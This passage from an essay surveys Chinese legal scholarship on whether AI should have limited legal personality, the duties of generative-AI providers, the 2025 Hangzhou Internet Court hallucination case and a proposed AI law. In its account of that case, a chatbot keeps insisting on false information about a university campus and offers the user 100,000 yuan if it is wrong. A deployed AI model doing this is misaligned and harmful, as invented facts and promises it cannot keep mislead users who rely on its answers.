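Yuan and the defenders of fictional personality differ mostly in the terms they use. Yang and Zhang grant AI only part of the capacities of other subjects and call their liability scheme "limited", while Yuan appealed in 2020 to the history of fictional persons. Both sides would leave humans to pay. The register in Yang and Zhang's proposal is a real addition, but Yuan could adopt it without changing anything else in his own.

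Yuan and Guo disagree in substance if Guo's reduction is a true cap, because the cap moves part of the loss from investors to victims. They also disagree about why AI deserves the status, since Yuan's functional argument does not depend on any claim about the machine's mind. That brings Yuan closer to Shi, though Shi sees no urgency in granting the status. Yin Qiushi (2024) is more sceptical still, arguing in *民事法律关系理论视角下的人工智能* that AI cannot be a subject that acts and that, although it might hold rights, the benefits would be small and the costs high.

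The label "limited personality" also leaves open who is liable. Song Hualin and Tang Man (2024), in *人工智能体执法并承担执法责任的可能性*, use it for AI that does routine work for public authorities, and suggest that the AI, its supplier and the authority could share liability. Yuan's veil rule instead places liability on the people behind the AI.

Yuan's and Sun Na's proposals differ little when applied to the accident, so Guo's care robot is a better test. Under guardianship, the robot could reorder soap on its own but would need approval for an expensive purchase. Yuan limits the AI's personality but does not specify in the 2020 abstract which contracts it may make alone. If he accepted a similar approval rule, the two proposals would be hard to tell apart in practice.

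## Generative AI: Yuan's later work, new objections and the courts

Yuan wrote his 2017 and 2020 articles before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He later turned to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request. *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* (2024), roughly "a legal response to the governance of generative AI", lists him as an associate researcher at Shanghai University's law school. It appeared in the same journal as his functional argument but has a different emphasis.

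### From the machine's status to the company's duties

In the abstract, Yuan calls generative AI a production tool with human-like abilities to reason and act. He argues that it has created problems in intellectual property, criminal law and data use that existing law does not cover, and that private technology capital is coming to hold the real power in the digital space. He thinks regulators focus too much on algorithms and neglect the overall duties of the responsible parties.

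This could matter for online abuse, which Yuan lists among the article's keywords. Suppose pupils use a chatbot to write hundreds of insulting messages about a classmate. A regulator could know exactly how the algorithm works and still not know whether the company should have blocked the requests or what it must do when the classmate's parents complain.

Calling AI a tool doesn't necessarily imply the object view, since it seems that a Chinese lawyer can use the word in an economic sense and still consider AI a possible legal subject. Liu Xianquan (2024), in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成*, also calls generative AI a new production tool, yet argues that it may come to bear criminal responsibility. Liu thinks that ChatGPT is still weak AI, but that the lack of a life or a human brain does not rule out a will of its own.

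Yuan's term for the ability to act, 行为能力, also points towards his old position, because it is civil law's term for capacity to act, which only legal subjects have. In 2017 he argued that AI should have legal personality because it had an independent capacity to act. In the 2024 abstract he keeps something like that premise but does not draw the conclusion, and mentions neither limited personality nor the AI veil. He also leaves both out of the abstract of *智能技术变革下教育的系统性风险及其法律规制* (2024), where he warns that power over education may pass to technology capital and asks for rules that put people first.

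This looks like a change of subject, since Yuan does not retract limited personality. The two approaches are compatible because the veil rule concerns who pays after an accident, while duties govern what a company must do beforehand. But the new emphasis makes Zheng's objection harder to answer. If the law specifies what developers and providers must do, and holds them liable when they fail, there is even less need for an additional legal person.

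The change helps Yuan answer Liu Yanhong's complaint about false problems, because online abuse and copyright disputes are real whatever the machine's status. It helps less with Feng Jie's condition of will, because Yuan does not claim in the paper's abstract that generative AI can recognise a duty as binding.

### Dignity and the two meanings of personality

Li Ling and colleagues at Fudan University's institute of Marxist studies cite both of Yuan's earlier articles and credit the 2017 one with the idea that registration and compulsory insurance could secure responsibility for an AI with limited personality. Sun Zhanli's summary of that article does not mention registration, so Yuan may have been closer to Yang and Zhang from the start than the summary suggests.

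Their main objection to the functional debate is that one must ask what a subject is before asking whether it would be useful to treat AI as one. They define a subject as a being with self-awareness that acts on the world for its own purposes. They argue that generative AI has no such purposes, because it carries out human instructions and solves problems in closed settings. The point about closed settings is dated, since AI agents now break a broad goal into steps and carry them out in settings nobody fully specified, though a human usually still supplies the goal.

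The argument from dignity rests on Immanuel Kant's view that things have only relative value, as means to somebody's ends, whereas persons are ends in themselves and have dignity. Li Ling and colleagues conclude that something with "personality" cannot be a tool. They therefore reject "instrumental personality", a term they attribute to Yuan's 2020 article, and "limited personality" as careless combinations of words. They also fear that giving AI personality would gradually erode what makes human beings distinctive.

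This dispute arises partly because the Chinese word 人格 can mean either moral personality, as in "human dignity", or legal personality. A company has only legal personality. Li Ling and colleagues accept that a company's legal capacity is a product of legislative technique, which lawmakers can grant and take away. Yuan can reply that he wants only legal personality for AI, and that it can be limited even if dignity cannot.

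They answer that a company always has human beings in it. They regard this as the minimum requirement for legal personality, and a fully automated AI would not meet it. The point is close to Feng Jie's argument about companies. Yuan's veil rule, which involves looking for people behind the AI, only partly answers it.

The argument is weakest on future systems. Li Ling and colleagues say that even a self-aware AI would remain a tool and could not have personality comparable to a human being's. But in the passage they quote, Kant gives absolute worth to human beings "and all rational beings". If self-awareness and reason make someone a person, a machine with both should qualify. If being built for human use disqualifies a machine whatever its mind is like, the long discussion of self-awareness is irrelevant.

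Their practical argument is better. They describe a death during an operation with a da Vinci surgical robot, which investigators attributed mainly to the surgeon's error. They say that in such accidents operators tend to blame the equipment, manufacturers look for exemptions from product liability, and the victim struggles to recover anything. A robot with legal personality would give operators and manufacturers another party to blame. That is a serious risk in Shi's scheme, where the owner of an insured robot is not personally liable. Yuan's veil rule guards against it if the victim can use the rule without first proving an abuse.

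Li Ling and colleagues concede that many developers, operators and users may together cause a harmful result. This makes responsibility harder to trace but, in their view, does not remove it. Where a system does something nobody expected, they would hold the people involved jointly liable, or strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

### The service provider as the person behind the AI

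In *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* (2024), Yang Xianbin (not the Yang Qingwang discussed earlier) is more specific about which people should pay. Yang denies that systems such as ChatGPT are civil subjects and holds the service provider liable for the harm they cause. The provider both produces content and manages a platform, so it has a duty to keep the service safe, for example by reviewing content.

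A provider that breaks this duty would normally have what Chinese lawyers call supplementary liability. For example, if an intruder injures a guest at a hotel with poor security, the intruder must pay first. The hotel then covers some or all of what the intruder cannot pay, depending on how badly it failed, and may claim that money back from the intruder.

Suppose a user has a chatbot write a false story about a restaurant and posts it, which costs the restaurant 100,000 yuan. If the user can pay only 40,000 and the provider failed to review the content, the provider owes up to 60,000. If the provider knew or should have known what was happening, Yang Xianbin would make it jointly liable. The restaurant could then claim the full 100,000 from the provider, possibly with punitive damages. In some cases of illegal sources or illegal inputs, the provider would also lose its claim against the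 user. Yang Xianbin balances this with exemptions, including a version of the "safe harbour" that protects online platforms from liability for what their users do.

This achieves much of what Yuan's veil rule would achieve, but without a veil. It also distinguishes the user from the provider, which Yuan does not do in his 2020 abstract. However, Yang Xianbin's scheme depends on a breach of duty, so it offers little to someone harmed by a provider that met all its legal duties. A Hangzhou court decided such a case in 2025.

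### A chatbot's promise before the Hangzhou Internet Court

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot app about applying to a university, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in the newspaper 浙江法治报. The app gave him inaccurate information about a campus that, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, did not exist. Such inventions are known as hallucinations. Liang corrected the app, but it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When he supplied the university's own admissions information, the app admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

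He did, and claimed 9,999 yuan from the company that ran the app. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. In *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, Song and Wang (2026) note that the court published its own account of the case on 29 December. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The court held that AI is not a civil subject under current law and cannot make a declaration of intention, the legal term for a statement by which someone means to create rights or duties. The promise therefore did not bind the AI. Nor did it bind the company, for four reasons that 浙江法治报 reports:

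- An AI without civil status cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey an intention to pay.
- Neither common opinion nor business practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by what the AI generated.

Only the first reason depends on the status of AI. If a statute gave the chatbot limited personality, it might be able to act as an agent, but the company would still not have authorised the promise. The second reason is also compatible with ordinary automated sales.

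If limited personality allowed the chatbot to make binding promises, it would owe Liang 100,000 yuan, which it did not have. Under Yuan's veil rule, the debt might then pass to the company, and users would have an incentive to talk chatbots into generous promises. A legislature could prevent this by denying AI the capacity to make such promises, but Liang would then lose, as he did in court. Yuan therefore needs to specify which contracts an AI may make.

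Liang also argued that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend money checking it. The court treated generative AI as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply, and Liang had to show fault. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose against which to test its quality, that its output is not normally highly dangerous, and that providers cannot fully foresee or control what it generates. It also thought strict liability might hold back the industry.

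The court then held that the provider must strictly review content that the law prohibits, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found no fault by the company, no proof of loss and no proof that the error had affected Liang's decision. Song and Wang add that the court would expect more of services in fields such as health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

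The court in effect worked out the duties of the responsible party, as Yuan had asked in 2024, though only for one type of company. It also denied that AI has any civil status. The same court had already held another AI company liable in a copyright case. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, that company let users create and share models for generating images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court found that the company had failed in its duty of care, and the appeal court agreed.

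The hallucination ruling also exposes a disagreement over fault among opponents of AI personality. They all say that people or companies must answer for AI, but under fault liability a careful company pays nothing and the victim bears the loss. This dispute affects what victims receive more than the dispute over personality does. Li Ling and colleagues would allow strict liability for unexpected behaviour. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, rejects both legal subjectivity for AI and wider product liability, and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability.

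The judges applied existing legislation, which Yuan wants to change, and did not decide whether AI ought to have legal personality. Their ruling does not bind other Chinese courts, though Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University quoted by 浙江法治报, expects it to be an important reference for similar cases.

### The AI law that is still to come

Yuan called for an "AI Development Law" in 2017. The State Council proposed drafting an AI law in June 2023, according to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024). Three years later, scholars were still discussing what it should contain. In June 2026, Tongji University in Shanghai held a symposium on AI agent safety and AI legislation (Fudan University, *AI Agent Safety and Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2026). The same month, Sun Xiaoxia wrote in *中國人工智能立法* (2026) that China had committed to moving the drafting forward,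 and referred to the AI law as a future statute.

In the meantime, China regulates particular AI services. A University of Cologne blog describes national rules for "human-like interactive" AI, which cover services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules treat even an AI companion with a simulated personality as a service.

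The most detailed picture of a possible AI law comes from *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a proposal that seven experts published on 16 March 2024. Its general provisions place the duties of safety, fairness and transparency on developers, providers and users. These people and companies are also legally liable for developing, providing and using AI. None of the general provisions imposes a duty on AI itself. This is unsurprising, as one of the seven experts, Han Xuzhi, had published a 2019 article titled "AI is not a person".

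Much of what Yuan wanted in 2017 nevertheless appears in the proposal. Zhang and colleagues require human supervision and put people at the centre of AI development. They also include insurance, but the state would only encourage developers and providers to buy it, while Yuan wanted it to be compulsory. They protect intellectual property that people create with the help of AI, so AI does not need to be able to own a copyright.

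Sun Xiaoxia leaves a little room for limited personality. Sun thinks that many of AI's risks come from systems that can do more than they understand, and that developers, deployers and users should therefore bear most of the responsibility. But Sun also thinks the law can build a "responsibility interface" for a complex system, as it does for companies. If highly autonomous AI one day received limited personality, the purpose would be to assign responsibility and spread risk, and AI would still not be a subject.

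This is close to Yuan's functional argument, except that it denies the AI would be a subject. Whether the two positions really differ depends on what the interface can do. If it only gives victims one place to send their claims, the companies behind the AI can provide it themselves. If it can own money and be sued in its own name, it is already a legal subject by Feng Jie's reasoning.
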